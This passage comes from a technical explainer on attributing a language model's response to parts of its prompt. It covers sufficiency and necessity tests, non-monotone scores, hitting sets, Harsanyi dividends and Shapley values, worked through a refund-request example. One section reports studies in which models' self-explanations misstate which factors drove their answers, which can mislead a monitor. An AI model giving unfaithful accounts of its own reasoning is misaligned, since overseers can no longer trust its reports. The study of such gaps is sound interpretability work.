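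The more recent *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applies both measures to the words a language model cites as evidence for its own answers. Qwen2.5-7B was asked to classify pairs of Hindi sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither, copy out the words it relied on and explain its answer. When the explanation was in English instead of Hindi, masking the cited words changed the label less often (46% of cases versus 72%), but keeping only those words preserved the label more often (39% versus 25%). Accuracy was nearly the same in both conditions.

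This combination is weaker evidence that the model justified its answer after the fact than the team takes it to be. Words the model used can be sufficient without being necessary if the rest of the text supports the same label. With three possible labels, random guessing would preserve the label a third of the time, so preserving it 39% of the time is little evidence that the cited words were enough.

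### Searching for one set that meets both conditions

Instead of grading an existing explanation, an investigator can search for a small set of parts that does well on both tests. Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, combine the two conditions with a weight α between 0 and 1. If we measure distances as absolute differences, their method looks for the set E of at most k parts that minimises

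$$\alpha\,|v(N)-v(E)| + (1-\alpha)\,|v(N\setminus E)-v(\varnothing)|$$

The first term is zero if E alone gives the same score as the full prompt. The second is zero if removing E has the same effect as removing everything. A higher α gives more weight to sufficiency relative to necessity. The size limit matters because both terms are always zero when E is the full prompt.

| Set E | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
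|---|---|---|---|
| A or B alone | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D alone | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C alone | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| {A, B}, {A, D} or {B, D} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {A, C}, {B, C} or {C, D} | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the investigator allows only one sentence, the answer is D when the weight is below 0.5 and A or B when it is above 0.5. At 0.5, all three tie. If the investigator allows two sentences, {A, B}, {A, D} and {B, D} are all perfect at every weight. A program that returns just one of these sets might report that the refund depended on two pieces of evidence, on the customer's claim and the exemption, or on the courier's confirmation and the exemption. Changing the weight can't break this tie, so the investigator should report all three sets.

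Stricter conditions do separate them. Bharti and colleagues call a set "super sufficient" if every larger set containing it is also sufficient, which is what robustly sufficient means here. {A, D} and {B, D} qualify, but {A, B} does not, because adding C to it gives HOLD. A set is "super necessary" if removing it along with any other parts still gives the same score as the empty prompt. {A, B} qualifies, but {A, D} and {B, D} do not, because removing C as well leaves only B or only A, respectively, and either one brings the refund back.

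The smallest set that meets both stricter conditions is {A, B, D}. It contains everything that favoured the refund and leaves out C.

Bharti and colleagues also prove that a super sufficient set must overlap with every necessary set, provided that both meet their conditions closely enough. If the two didn't overlap, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient one intact, and the response would remain. Ordinary sufficiency doesn't guarantee an overlap. For example, A is sufficient and D is necessary, but they don't overlap.

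An earlier version, *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024), reports experiments on tables and images rather than text. One experiment used a network that detects bleeding in brain scans. In the scans shown, the sufficient regions covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary regions included at least part of every one. A single haemorrhage was enough for a positive result, so removing that result required hiding them all. The two tests differ in the same way when a document states a fact several times. The search for sufficient or necessary features is NP-hard in general, and the image experiments solved simplified versions of it.

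### Whether models name the factors that matter

Both tests can check a language model's own explanation of its answer. Pawar and colleagues ran their advisor and risk experiments mainly to do this. For each of 100 synthetic client profiles and 100 synthetic prompts, the model gave its decision and ranked the three factors it said had most influenced that decision, choosing from a fixed list. The researchers then tested the named and unnamed factors one at a time, running each altered input three times.

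Four of the eight models in the study are GPT-5.4 at different reasoning settings. The others are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The table gives averages over all eight.

| Measure | Advisor task | Risk task |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
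| Responses in which an unnamed factor had higher necessity than the weakest named one | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Responses in which an unnamed factor had higher sufficiency than the weakest named one | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The models' rankings contain some information, since random rankings would have an average correlation of zero, but they don't match the ordering from either test closely. No ranking could match both orderings perfectly, because the two agree only partly, but a model could have matched one of them much better. Correlations for individual models ranged from 0.014 (Haiku's ranking against necessity in the risk task) to 0.755 (Gemini's ranking against sufficiency in the same task).

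The rates for unnamed factors are hard to compare between tasks. A client profile has 18 fields, so 15 are left after the model names three. A prompt in the risk task has three or four risky passages, so at most one is left if the model names three that are present. If no scores were tied, a random choice of three fields out of 18 would leave out a field stronger than one of those chosen 99.9% of the time. For three passages out of four, the rate would be 75%. The models' rates were much lower.

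Some of the missed factors were strong, though. In the advisor task, the highest-scoring unnamed field had an average necessity of 0.698, close to the 0.731 of the field the model named first. Its average sufficiency, 0.492, was higher than that of any named field.

Noise may explain part of this, because the comparison is between the highest-scoring of many unnamed factors and the lowest-scoring of three named ones. Suppose that changing a named field altered the recommendation in 60% of runs, and changing any of the other 15 altered it in 20%. With three independent runs per field, some unnamed field would still outscore the lowest-scoring named one in about 65% of responses. Pawar and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where repeated runs differ less, so noise probably affected their results less than this. More runs per factor would show how much of the 57.6% is noise.

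How often a model's explanations mention a factor can also mislead someone who monitors them. In the risk task, jailbreak attempts (text meant to get around a model's rules) were the factor most often mentioned when present, but harmful requests had the highest necessity and sufficiency.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.4 choose which factors to name. The share of its responses that left out a factor with higher sufficiency fell from 76% without reasoning to 40% at the highest setting in the advisor task, and from 25% to 3% in the risk task. Its ranking of the named factors did not improve as steadily.

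*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at a related task, editing an input to change their own prediction. Model size had a correlation of 0.87 with the success rate. A successful edit shows that the prediction depended on the changed words, but not that those words would have been sufficient to produce it.

Pawar and colleagues point out that other tasks and prompts may give different results. A correct explanation can also score badly when factors are tested one at a time. If a model gave A, B and D as its reasons for the refund, it would have named every factor that favoured REFUND, but A and B would score near zero on necessity. No ranking of the three could match both tests, because D comes first by necessity and last by sufficiency.

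## When keeping more of the prompt weakens the response

The customer's claim, A, is enough for a refund on its own. Keeping the freeze sentence, C, as well lowers the REFUND rate from 90% to 10%. Keeping the exemption, D, along with both raises the rate back to 90%. The score v is not monotone, because keeping an additional part sometimes lowers it.

Removing a second part of the prompt can also undo the effect of removing the first. D is necessary because removing it from the full prompt makes the refund disappear. But removing C as well brings the refund back, because {A, B} gives REFUND 90% of the time. So {D} is a breaking set, but the larger set {C, D} is not. Reading "D is necessary" as "there is no refund without D" would be wrong for three of the eight prompts that lack D.

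The two basic tests don't detect this effect because C lowers the rate only when added to {A}, {B} or {A, B}, and neither test includes those comparisons.

### Why keeping a part can lower the score

C is a suppressor, a part of the prompt that makes the response less likely. It lowers the REFUND rate by giving the model a reason to answer HOLD, and D cancels this effect.

Text can also lower the score without containing any reason against the response. An unrelated sentence may make the model rely less on the sentences that support the answer.

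Sometimes the removal method causes the weaker response. If an investigator replaces sentences with "UNKNOWN" instead of deleting them, the model may treat the word as a sign that the customer's file is incomplete and answer HOLD. Deleting the placeholder would then raise the REFUND rate, even though nothing in the original prompt had suppressed it.

Finding out which of these is responsible matters because a suppressor belongs in the explanation of the response, while a placeholder effect is a flaw in the test. To tell a suppressor from a distraction, the investigator can replace the part with an unrelated sentence of similar length. If the rate falls just as far, the content of the original part was probably not the reason.

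### Filling the gaps at random

Averaging over many contexts does not solve the problem. Suppose the investigator includes each sentence outside the retained set with probability one half, instead of deleting them all. The table shows how often the resulting prompt meets the refund condition, "(A or B) and (not C, or D)".

| Sentences fixed in the prompt | Prompts that meet the condition | Probability | Average REFUND rate |
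|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9 of 16 | 0.5625 | 55% |
| A | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 70% |
| A, C | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A, C, D | 2 of 2 | 1 | 90% |

The probability still falls when C joins A, and it ends up lower than with nothing fixed at all.

*Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem for classifiers. It studies sets of input features that, when fixed, preserve the prediction with probability at least δ while the other features take random values. This probability is the number of inputs that contain the fixed features and give the original prediction, divided by the number of inputs that contain the fixed features. Fixing another feature reduces both counts, so the probability can rise or fall. Adding C to {A} reduces the first count from 6 to 2 and the second from 8 to 4, so the probability falls from 0.75 to 0.5. With δ = 0.7,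 {A} qualifies, {A, C} does not, and {A, C, D} does.

Izza and colleagues propose a monotone substitute. Instead of asking how often the prediction changes among the inputs that contain the fixed features, they take the share of all inputs that contain those features and also give a different prediction:

$$P(\text{different prediction and } S \text{ present}) \le \delta$$

Fixing more features can only remove inputs from this count, so the probability never rises. For the refund request, the probability is 0.4375 with no features fixed, 0.125 with A fixed, still 0.125 with A and C fixed, and 0 with A, C and D fixed.

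This makes searches easier, but the new score can be misleading because adding a part never worsens a set's score. Both {A, B} and {A, B, C} score 0.0625, although the refund condition holds in three quarters of the prompts that contain A and B and in only half of those that also contain C. If an investigator fixed ten sentences of a long prompt, the score could not exceed 0.001, whatever the sentences were about.

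Averaging over inputs also restores monotonicity. *Unifying Formal Explanations* compares the probability for one input with the average over all inputs, and proves that the average never falls when more features are fixed. In the refund example, the inputs are the 16 versions of the prompt, and fixing a sentence means keeping it present or absent, as it is in the given version. On average, a randomly completed prompt gets the same answer as the original version with probability 0.51 when nothing is fixed, 0.58 when A is fixed, 0.66 when A and C are fixed, and 0.81 when A, C and D are fixed.

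On average, though, knowing more about a prompt never makes its answer harder to predict. Suppose a share p of the prompts in a group give REFUND. Two prompts drawn at random from the group then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Fixing another sentence splits the group into smaller ones, and because this function curves upwards, its average over the smaller groups is at least as high as its value for the original group.

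C improves the average because knowing whether there is a freeze helps to predict the answer, including when that answer is HOLD. The average is useful for describing how the shop's model treats refund requests in general, but it doesn't explain why one particular request led to a refund.

### What non-monotonicity costs

If v is monotone, an investigator can confirm that a sufficient set is minimal by removing each part in turn while keeping the others. For a set of ten parts, that takes ten prompts. If v is not monotone, a much smaller subset may be sufficient even though removing any one part loses the response. Without further assumptions, the investigator can rule that out only by testing all 1,023 proper subsets.

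Theoretical results for classifiers support the same conclusion. Izza and colleagues prove that deciding whether a given set reaches the probability δ is PP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula is true for most of its possible inputs. Finding the smallest such set is harder still, because it also requires searching over sets.

The contrast is clearest for decision trees, which are simple enough for a person to read. A program can find a minimal set of fixed features in polynomial time if the set must guarantee the prediction. Arenas and colleagues proved in 2022 that the problem becomes NP-hard when the features only have to preserve the prediction with a certain probability. *Unifying Formal Explanations* connects this difference to the lack of monotonicity in the probabilistic case.

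When the score is averaged over inputs, minimal sets for decision trees are again easy to find. The same holds for neural networks if the inputs come from a fixed dataset, while finding one for a single prediction remains NP-hard. An efficient method can also guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest size for the averaged score, but for a single prediction the paper rules out any bounded guarantee.

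These are worst-case results, so some prompts may still be easy to explain. An investigator can test all 16 versions of the refund request in an afternoon. But for a long prompt, no shortcut is guaranteed to find a minimal set without some assumption about how the parts combine.

### How searches go wrong

A single deletion pass can stop too early. Suppose an investigator starts from the full refund request and tries to delete D, C, A and B in that order.

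| Sentence tried | What would remain | REFUND rate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | A, B, C | 10% | keep D |
| C | A, B, D | 90% | delete C |
| A | B, D | 90% | delete A |
| B | D | 10% | keep B |

The pass ends at {B, D}, although {B} is sufficient. D was needed only while C was in the prompt, and the investigator didn't try deleting it again after C was gone. This happens whenever D comes before C, which is the case in 12 of the 24 possible orders. A second pass fixes the problem here, because the investigator can now delete D.

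Keeping more of the prompt doesn't always help. In one possible variant, the model also answers HOLD if the exemption appears without the freeze, perhaps because mentioning only the exemption suggests that something is missing. REFUND then requires A or B, and C and D (the freeze and the exemption) must be both present or both absent.

Backward deletion can remove B from the full prompt and reach {A, C, D}. It then can't remove any other single part, because deleting A removes the last evidence of a lost parcel, and deleting C or D separates the pair. Yet {A} is sufficient, as the investigator would find by deleting C and D together. Trying every pair takes only three prompts when three parts remain, but 435 when 30 remain.

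A leave-one-out test on this variant is also misleading. C and D both count as necessary, so the shop might conclude that the refund depended on a freeze on refunds.

Running both searches is useful because forward addition finds {A} at the first step, in the variant as well as the original example. If forward addition returns {A} and backward deletion returns {A, C, D}, the investigator can conclude that C and D matter only in relation to each other.

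### Sets that work whatever else is kept

A robustly sufficient set avoids the problem by definition. It has to produce the response whichever of the other parts are also in the prompt. In terms of scores, the investigator replaces v(S) with the lowest score of any prompt that contains S:

$$v_{\min}(S) = \min_{S \subseteq T \subseteq N} v(T)$$

This score is monotone even when v is not. Adding a part to S shortens the list of prompts that contain S, and the minimum of a shorter list can't be lower.

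For {A}, the minimum is 10%, because {A, C} is on the list. For {A, D}, it is 90%, because {A, D}, {A, B, D}, {A, C, D} and {A, B, C, D} all give REFUND. The minimal robustly sufficient sets are {A, D} and {B, D}. A deletion pass that uses this score finds one of these sets whatever order it tries the sentences in, and it never has to retry a sentence.

The faulty pass described above also ended at {B, D}. That is not a minimal sufficient set, since B alone is enough in an otherwise empty prompt. But it may explain the refund in the full prompt better than B alone, because it includes the exemption that overcame the freeze.

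Robust sufficiency can also be too strict. In the variant, where C and D must go together, the minimal robustly sufficient sets are {A, C, D} and {B, C, D}. They include the freeze sentence only because a prompt with the exemption and no freeze would lead to HOLD. If nobody would ever write such a prompt, the investigator could treat C and D as one part, and {A} and {B} would then be robustly sufficient.

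The main drawback is the number of prompts required. An investigator can confirm that {A, D} is robustly sufficient with four prompts, but would need 2⁴⁸ to do the same for two sentences out of 50, one for each combination of the others. In practice, investigators can only test a random sample of these. If each part other than A has an even chance of being kept, C appears without D in a quarter of the prompts that contain A, and a sample of twenty such prompts has only a 0.3% chance of missing that combination. A failure that requires ten particular sentences to be present would occur in about one prompt in a thousand, so a small sample would probably miss it.

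### Deriving one kind of set from the other

Robustly sufficient sets and breaking sets determine each other. The minimal breaking sets of the refund request are {D} and {A, B}. A robustly sufficient set must contain at least one member of each, and the minimal sets that do are {A, D} and {B, D}. Conversely, the minimal sets that contain at least one member of {A, D} and one of {B, D} are {D} and {A, B}. Mathematicians call these minimal hitting sets.

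A set S fails to be robustly sufficient if some prompt that contains S doesn't produce the response. The parts missing from that prompt form a breaking set, and none of them belongs to S. So S is robustly sufficient exactly when it overlaps with every breaking set. Checking the minimal breaking sets is enough, because every other breaking set contains one.

Izza and colleagues credit this result to a 2020 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues. It relates two kinds of explanation for a classifier's prediction, the minimal sets of features that guarantee it and the minimal sets that someone could change to get a different one. The proof built on R. Reiter's work on diagnosing which components of a system are faulty. Izza and colleagues use their monotone substitute to extend the relation to probabilities.

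Ordinary sufficient sets don't have this relation unless v is monotone, as {A} and {D} show.

The relation also explains why D is necessary both under Huang and colleagues' definition and in the removal test. It implies that a part is in every minimal robustly sufficient set exactly when removing that part alone breaks the response. It also implies that a part is in some minimal robustly sufficient set exactly when it is in some minimal breaking set.

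An investigator can use the relation to search for robustly sufficient sets:

1. Choose a smallest possible selection that overlaps with every breaking set found so far.
2. Test it together with different combinations of the other parts.
3. If one of these prompts loses the response, add its missing parts to the list as a new breaking set and go back to step 1.
4. If none does, the selection is robustly sufficient as far as the tests can tell.

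Suppose a leave-one-out test has found only one breaking set, {D}. The first selection is then {D}, and the investigator tests it together with C. The prompt {C, D} gives REFUND 10% of the time, so the missing sentences, {A, B}, are a new breaking set. The next selection is {A, D}, and all four prompts that contain it give REFUND. If every combination has been tested, this selection is also minimal, because any smaller one would include no sentence from at least one of the breaking sets.

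### Placeholders in prompts about human choices

Language models sometimes perform better with less of the prompt. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) fine-tuned models to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Each prompt contained the participant's instructions, what they saw on each trial, the feedback, and their past choices. Oh and Gobet then reduced the prompts in three stages and measured how much of the models' predictive ability remained, on a scale where 1 means no loss and 0 means chance.

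| Version of the prompt | Instructions | Stimuli and feedback | Past choices | Average retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | full | full | kept | 1.00 |
| Instructions removed | none | full | kept | 0.84 |
| Content masked | list of possible responses | placeholders such as "some points" | kept | −0.12 |
| History only | list of possible responses | none | kept | −0.26 |

The averages across eight models and 27 experiments fall at every stage. Results also fall at every stage in 18 of the individual experiments, but in the other nine, at least one reduced version did better than the version before it.

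Oh and Gobet discount five of the nine because the order changed only between the last two versions, where predictions were already at or below chance. Four of the differences were smaller than 0.03 on the retention scale. The fifth looked large only because the models had predicted little better than chance with the full prompt, so the calculation divided a small difference by a small number.

Oh and Gobet regard the other four cases as genuine. In two experiments, the models predicted better from past choices alone than from the version with placeholders (0.42 against 0.20, and 0.57 against 0.37). In the other two, the models predicted better with masked content than with full content and no instructions (0.87 against 0.63, and 0.16 against −0.31). At least eight of the nine models tested showed the same pattern in each case. Oh and Gobet suggest that the models may have treated a phrase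 like "some points" as a real value, or treated the trials as part of the wrong task when the instructions were missing.

The first pair of experiments is the better evidence. Both versions contain the same list of possible responses, so they differ mainly in the text with placeholders, and keeping that text made predictions worse. In the second pair, the version with masked content contains the list and the version without instructions doesn't. The list itself could explain the improvement, so this comparison doesn't show that keeping more text lowered the score.

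Centaur's average prediction error first rose and then fell as more of the prompt was removed in a task about a virtual subway network. Centaur is an earlier model of the same kind, with 70 billion parameters. Its error was 1.16 with the full prompt, 1.46 without instructions, 1.41 with masked content, and 1.30 with only past choices. Chance performance would give an error of 1.61. Someone who compared only the first two versions would have expected the error to keep rising.

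### Irrelevant sentences before a question

Ordinary text can weaken a response, just as an experimenter's placeholders can. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put unrelated statements in front of questions with known answers. In their example, the prompt is "The capital of Germany is" and the score is the logit of "Berlin". Adding "Computers are useful" lowers the logit by 1.1. A longer sentence about computers lowers it by 2.3, and the single word "Calculator" by 0.2. Relevant text has the opposite effect, even when it is about another country. Adding "The capital of France is Paris" raises the logit by 1.8.

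This is a direct example of a non-monotone score, because the longer prompt contains everything in the shorter one. But the logits of other answers may fall too, so the team also measured the margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest competitor. The table shows the average change in the correct answer's logit and in the margin for a short unrelated statement and for an unrelated paragraph of about 100 tokens.

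| Model | Short: logit | Short: margin | Paragraph: logit | Paragraph: margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral-7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia-6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

The paragraph reduced the margin for every model. For Llama, the correct answer's probability relative to its strongest competitor fell to about 30% of what it had been. The short statement had a weaker effect, and it increased the margin for Qwen. For Llama and Mistral, most of the drop in the logit after the short statement did not affect the margin, so measuring only the logit would exaggerate the harm.

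Kukreja and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models and identified attention heads (the components that carry information from one position in the text to another) whose support for the correct answer weakened when irrelevant text was present. Most of that loss occurred because the question itself contributed less support. The irrelevant words added support for other tokens, but on average they contributed almost nothing directly against the correct answer. In the refund request, by contrast, sentence C gives a reason for HOLD.

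The team then blocked about ten of these heads in each model from reading the added context. This recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks with irrelevant material, which supports the claim that the added text caused at least part of the loss. The study covers small open models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and the effect may be weaker in current chat models.

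### Words that steer reasoning

In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) use "non-monotonic" in a different sense. They removed one earlier word at a time from a model's written reasoning and measured how much its probabilities for the next token changed. They plotted this change against the removed word's distance from the next token, and call the curve non-monotonic because it has sharp spikes instead of declining smoothly.

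That does not show whether keeping more text lowers a score. The measure records only the size of a change, so a word that supports the prediction can have the same value as one that suppresses it. The curve could decline smoothly even if v is non-monotone, and it could fail to decline smoothly even if v is monotone.

In a more relevant experiment, they identified, for each question, the prompt word that most affected the response among those the model itself had classified as irrelevant. They then set the model's stored information for that word to zero and generated a new response. On GSM8K, which contains school math problems, this raised the accuracy of Qwen-3.5-4B from 72.3% to 81.2%. The average gain over five benchmarks was 3.9 percentage points for this model and between 1.1 and 1.5 points for three larger ones.

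These gains suggest that some words lead models away from correct answers, but there are reasons for caution. Setting a word's stored information to zero is not the same as deleting the word, because the stored information for later words already includes some of its meaning. The result also depends heavily on which word is suppressed. Suppressing the most influential word, without asking the model whether it was relevant, lowered accuracy on GSM8K to 44.2%. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the main comparison on 300 questions with random sampling, the gain was 5.5 points instead of 8.9. Deleting the selected words and rerunning the prompt would directly test whether the score is non-monotone.

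### Checking a prompt for non-monotone effects

The two basic tests are sometimes enough to show that v isn't monotone, with no further runs. This happens when one part is sufficient alone and a different part is necessary. For example, A alone gives REFUND, but the full prompt without D does not, although it still contains A, so something else in that larger prompt must have lowered the score. More generally, v can't be monotone if a sufficient set and a breaking set have no parts in common.

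If the tests show no such conflict, the investigator can build a series of nested prompts, starting with the empty prompt and adding one part at a time. Adding the parts in the order A, C, D, B gives REFUND rates of 10%, 90%, 10%, 90% and 90%. The rate falls from 90% to 10% when C is added, which shows that C suppresses the response.

One series may not show the fall, because it appears in only six of the 24 possible orders, those where C comes after at least one of A and B and before D. Ten random orders would include at least one of the six about 94% of the time. Adding irrelevant sentences to the prompt doesn't change these odds, since only the relative order of A, B, C and D matters.

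Each prompt in the series must contain all of the previous one, including the fixed instructions, and the investigator should delete omitted parts rather than replace them with placeholders. A series for a prompt with 50 parts involves 50 comparisons, some of which may show a weaker response by chance, so the investigator should confirm any apparent weakening with fresh runs.

Removing a second part of the prompt can show why the first is necessary. After finding that sentence D is necessary, the investigator leaves it out and removes each of the other sentences in turn.

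| Removed along with D | Still in the prompt | REFUND rate |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | A, B, C | 10% |
| A | B, C | 10% |
| B | A, C | 10% |
| C | A, B | 90% |

The refund returns only when C is also removed. D was therefore necessary because it cancelled C, so an accurate explanation has to include both sentences. For a prompt with 50 parts, three of them necessary, these checks take 147 prompts, compared with 1,225 for removing every possible pair.

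If removing a second part never restores the response, the first part may provide support that nothing else in the prompt can replace, or it may cancel several suppressors. If the shop's prompt announced the freeze in two sentences, removing D and only one of them would leave the other, and the model would still answer HOLD. The investigator would have to remove both sentences along with D to restore the refund answer.

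## Measuring interactions among a few parts

Parts of a prompt interact when their joint effect differs from the sum of the effects of the individual parts and smaller groups of them. In the refund request, there are several interactions among the customer's claim (A), the courier's confirmation (B), the freeze (C) and the exemption (D). The removal and retention tests can miss interactions, but with only a few parts, an investigator can run every combination and measure them directly.

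The arithmetic is easier if we score each prompt by its REFUND rate, rescaled so that 10% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1. Multiplying an effect by 0.8 converts it back into a difference in rates.

### Two parts and four prompts

To measure the interaction between two parts, the investigator runs four prompts that differ only in which of the two they contain:

$$v(\text{both}) - v(\text{first only}) - v(\text{second only}) + v(\text{neither})$$

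The interaction between two parts is the effect of the first part when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. It is zero if the two effects simply add together.

| Pair | Other sentences kept | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Interaction | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C, D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Either is enough |
| A and C | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | C suppresses the effect of A |
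| A and D | C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 | Both are needed |
| C and D | A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 | D cancels C |
| A and D | none | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Only A matters |

The sign of an interaction doesn't identify the pattern, because −1 can mean redundancy or suppression, and +1 can mean joint support or cancellation. The +1 for C and D is cancellation. The refund appears without either the freeze (C) or the exemption (D), and D only stops C from preventing it. A reader who saw only the +1 could mistake it for joint support, so investigators should report all four rates along with the interaction.

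If only these two parts can be removed, the interaction also measures the difference between the results of the two basic tests. For the first part, the removal test gives a drop of v(both) − v(second only), and the retention test gives a rise of v(first only) − v(neither). Subtracting the rise from the drop gives the formula above, so the interaction is negative for two redundant parts and positive for two parts that are both needed.

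The interaction between A and B depends on what else is in the prompt. It is −1 when C and D are both kept, when both are left out, and when only D is kept. But it is 0 when only C is kept, because the freeze then prevents a refund regardless of A and B.

The interaction also depends on the scale of the score. Suppose a model gives a response 10% of the time with neither part, 30% with either one alone and 50% with both. Each part adds 20 percentage points, so the interaction is zero when measured in rates. Measured in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), it is −0.5. An investigator who reports that two parts don't interact therefore has to say which scale was used. The refund example avoids this problem because it has only two possible rates, so changing the scale multiplies every interaction by the same positive number.

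### Harsanyi dividends

For larger groups, the standard generalisation is the Harsanyi dividend, which comes from game theory. Mathematicians call it a Möbius coefficient. The dividend of a group S is

$$I(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T)$$

The sum covers every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The result is the part of S's score that its smaller subgroups don't already explain. For two parts, it is the four-prompt contrast with everything else removed. For three, it takes eight prompts. The dividend of A, C and D, for example, is

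$$v(ACD) - v(AC) - v(AD) - v(CD) + v(A) + v(C) + v(D) - v(\varnothing) = 1 - 0 - 1 - 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 - 0 = 1$$

The refund rule gives all the dividends at once. Let each letter be 1 if its sentence is in the prompt and 0 if it is not. Then "A or B" is A + B − AB, and "not C, or D" is 1 − C + CD. Multiplying the two gives

$$v = A + B - AB - AC - BC + ABC + ACD + BCD - ABCD$$

Each term's coefficient is the dividend of its group, and any group not listed has a dividend of zero. The terms −AC and −BC account for the freeze blocking a refund that A or B would have produced, and ACD and BCD account for the exemption restoring it. ABC and −ABCD correct for double counting, because A and B support the same refund, which can be blocked or restored only once. The negative coefficient for all four sentences therefore doesn't mean that the full prompt works against a refund.

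A prompt's score is the sum of the terms whose sentences all appear in it. For {A, B, C}, this is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, call this property universal matching. It holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because the calculation only rewrites 16 scores as 16 coefficients. A perfect match is therefore no evidence that the model works with these groups internally.

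### Shapley values

The dividends determine the results of both basic tests. The rise from adding a part to the empty prompt is the dividend of that part alone. The drop from removing it from the full prompt is the sum of the dividends of all sets of parts that include it.

A Shapley value, another idea from game theory, lies between the two. It splits each dividend equally among the members of the group:

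$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{I(S)}{|S|}$$

For three of the refund sentences, the sums are

$$\phi_A = 1 - \tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

$$\phi_C = -\tfrac12 - \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = -\tfrac14$$

$$\phi_D = \tfrac13 + \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 = \tfrac{5}{12}$$

B has the same value as A. The four values add up to 1, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one.

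| Sentence | Rise when added to the empty prompt | Shapley value | Drop when removed from the full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5/12 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 5/12 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5/12 | 1 |

A is sufficient but not necessary and D is necessary but not sufficient, yet they have the same Shapley value. A shop that ranked its sentences by Shapley value couldn't tell from the ranking that deleting D loses the refund while deleting A changes nothing.

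Another way of computing the values makes the reason clearer. The investigator adds the sentences one at a time, in each of the 24 possible orders. A's Shapley value is the average change in the score when A is added. Adding A brings about the refund in the ten orders where A comes before B and no freeze is in force when A is added. Adding D also brings it about in ten orders, those where D comes after the freeze and at least one report of the lost parcel. The average reflects how often a sentence makes the difference, but not in which contexts.

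Shapley values show that C can prevent the refund, which both basic tests miss. C's value is negative because adding C removes the refund in six of the 24 orders and never produces it. But a part with a value near zero can still matter, because its helpful effects in some contexts can cancel out its harmful effects in others.

### Noise in interaction estimates

Scores estimated from repeated runs have sampling error, and an interaction combines the errors of many scores. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) prove that if each score has an independent error with variance σ², an interaction of order m has variance 2ᵐσ². This is because the interaction is calculated by adding and subtracting 2ᵐ scores, and the variances of their errors add up in either case.

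The table uses a standard error of 0.05 for each score, the value that 100 runs give for a rate of 50%. The last two columns show how many runs would reduce the standard error of the interaction to 0.05.

| Order | Scores combined | Standard error | Runs needed per prompt | Runs needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.07 | 200 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.10 | 400 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.14 | 800 | 6,400 |
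| 5 | 32 | 0.28 | 3,200 | 102,400 |

With 100 runs per prompt, a test at the 5% level would detect a fifth-order interaction only if it exceeded about 0.55. Many real effects on a response rate are smaller than that.

In the refund example, the large interactions are easy to find. Rates of 90% and 10% have a standard error of 0.03 with 100 runs, so the dividend of all four sentences, which is −0.8 when calculated from rates, has a standard error of 0.12. Groups whose true dividend is zero are harder to identify. Ren and colleagues count an interaction as important if it exceeds 5% of the largest one, or 0.04 here. An estimate for a pair has a standard error of 0.06, so a pair with no interaction would pass this cutoff about half the time. Investigators who work from sampled responses should instead compare each estimate with its own standard error.

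### AND terms and OR terms

Each Harsanyi dividend describes an AND relation, since its term counts only when every part of the group is present. Redundancy therefore takes many terms to describe. If a prompt states a fact six times and any one copy is enough for the response, 63 dividends are nonzero, one for every nonempty group of copies.

Quanshi Zhang's research group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which produced both of these papers, therefore added OR terms. An OR term counts as soon as at least one part of its group is present, so a single term covers all six copies. The method splits the score into two components, v = v_and + v_or, and computes

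$$I_{\text{and}}(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{and}}(T)$$

$$I_{\text{or}}(S) = -\sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v_{\text{or}}(N \setminus T)$$

The first formula is the Harsanyi dividend of one component. The second applies the same sum to the prompts that remain after removing each subset T, and reverses the sign.

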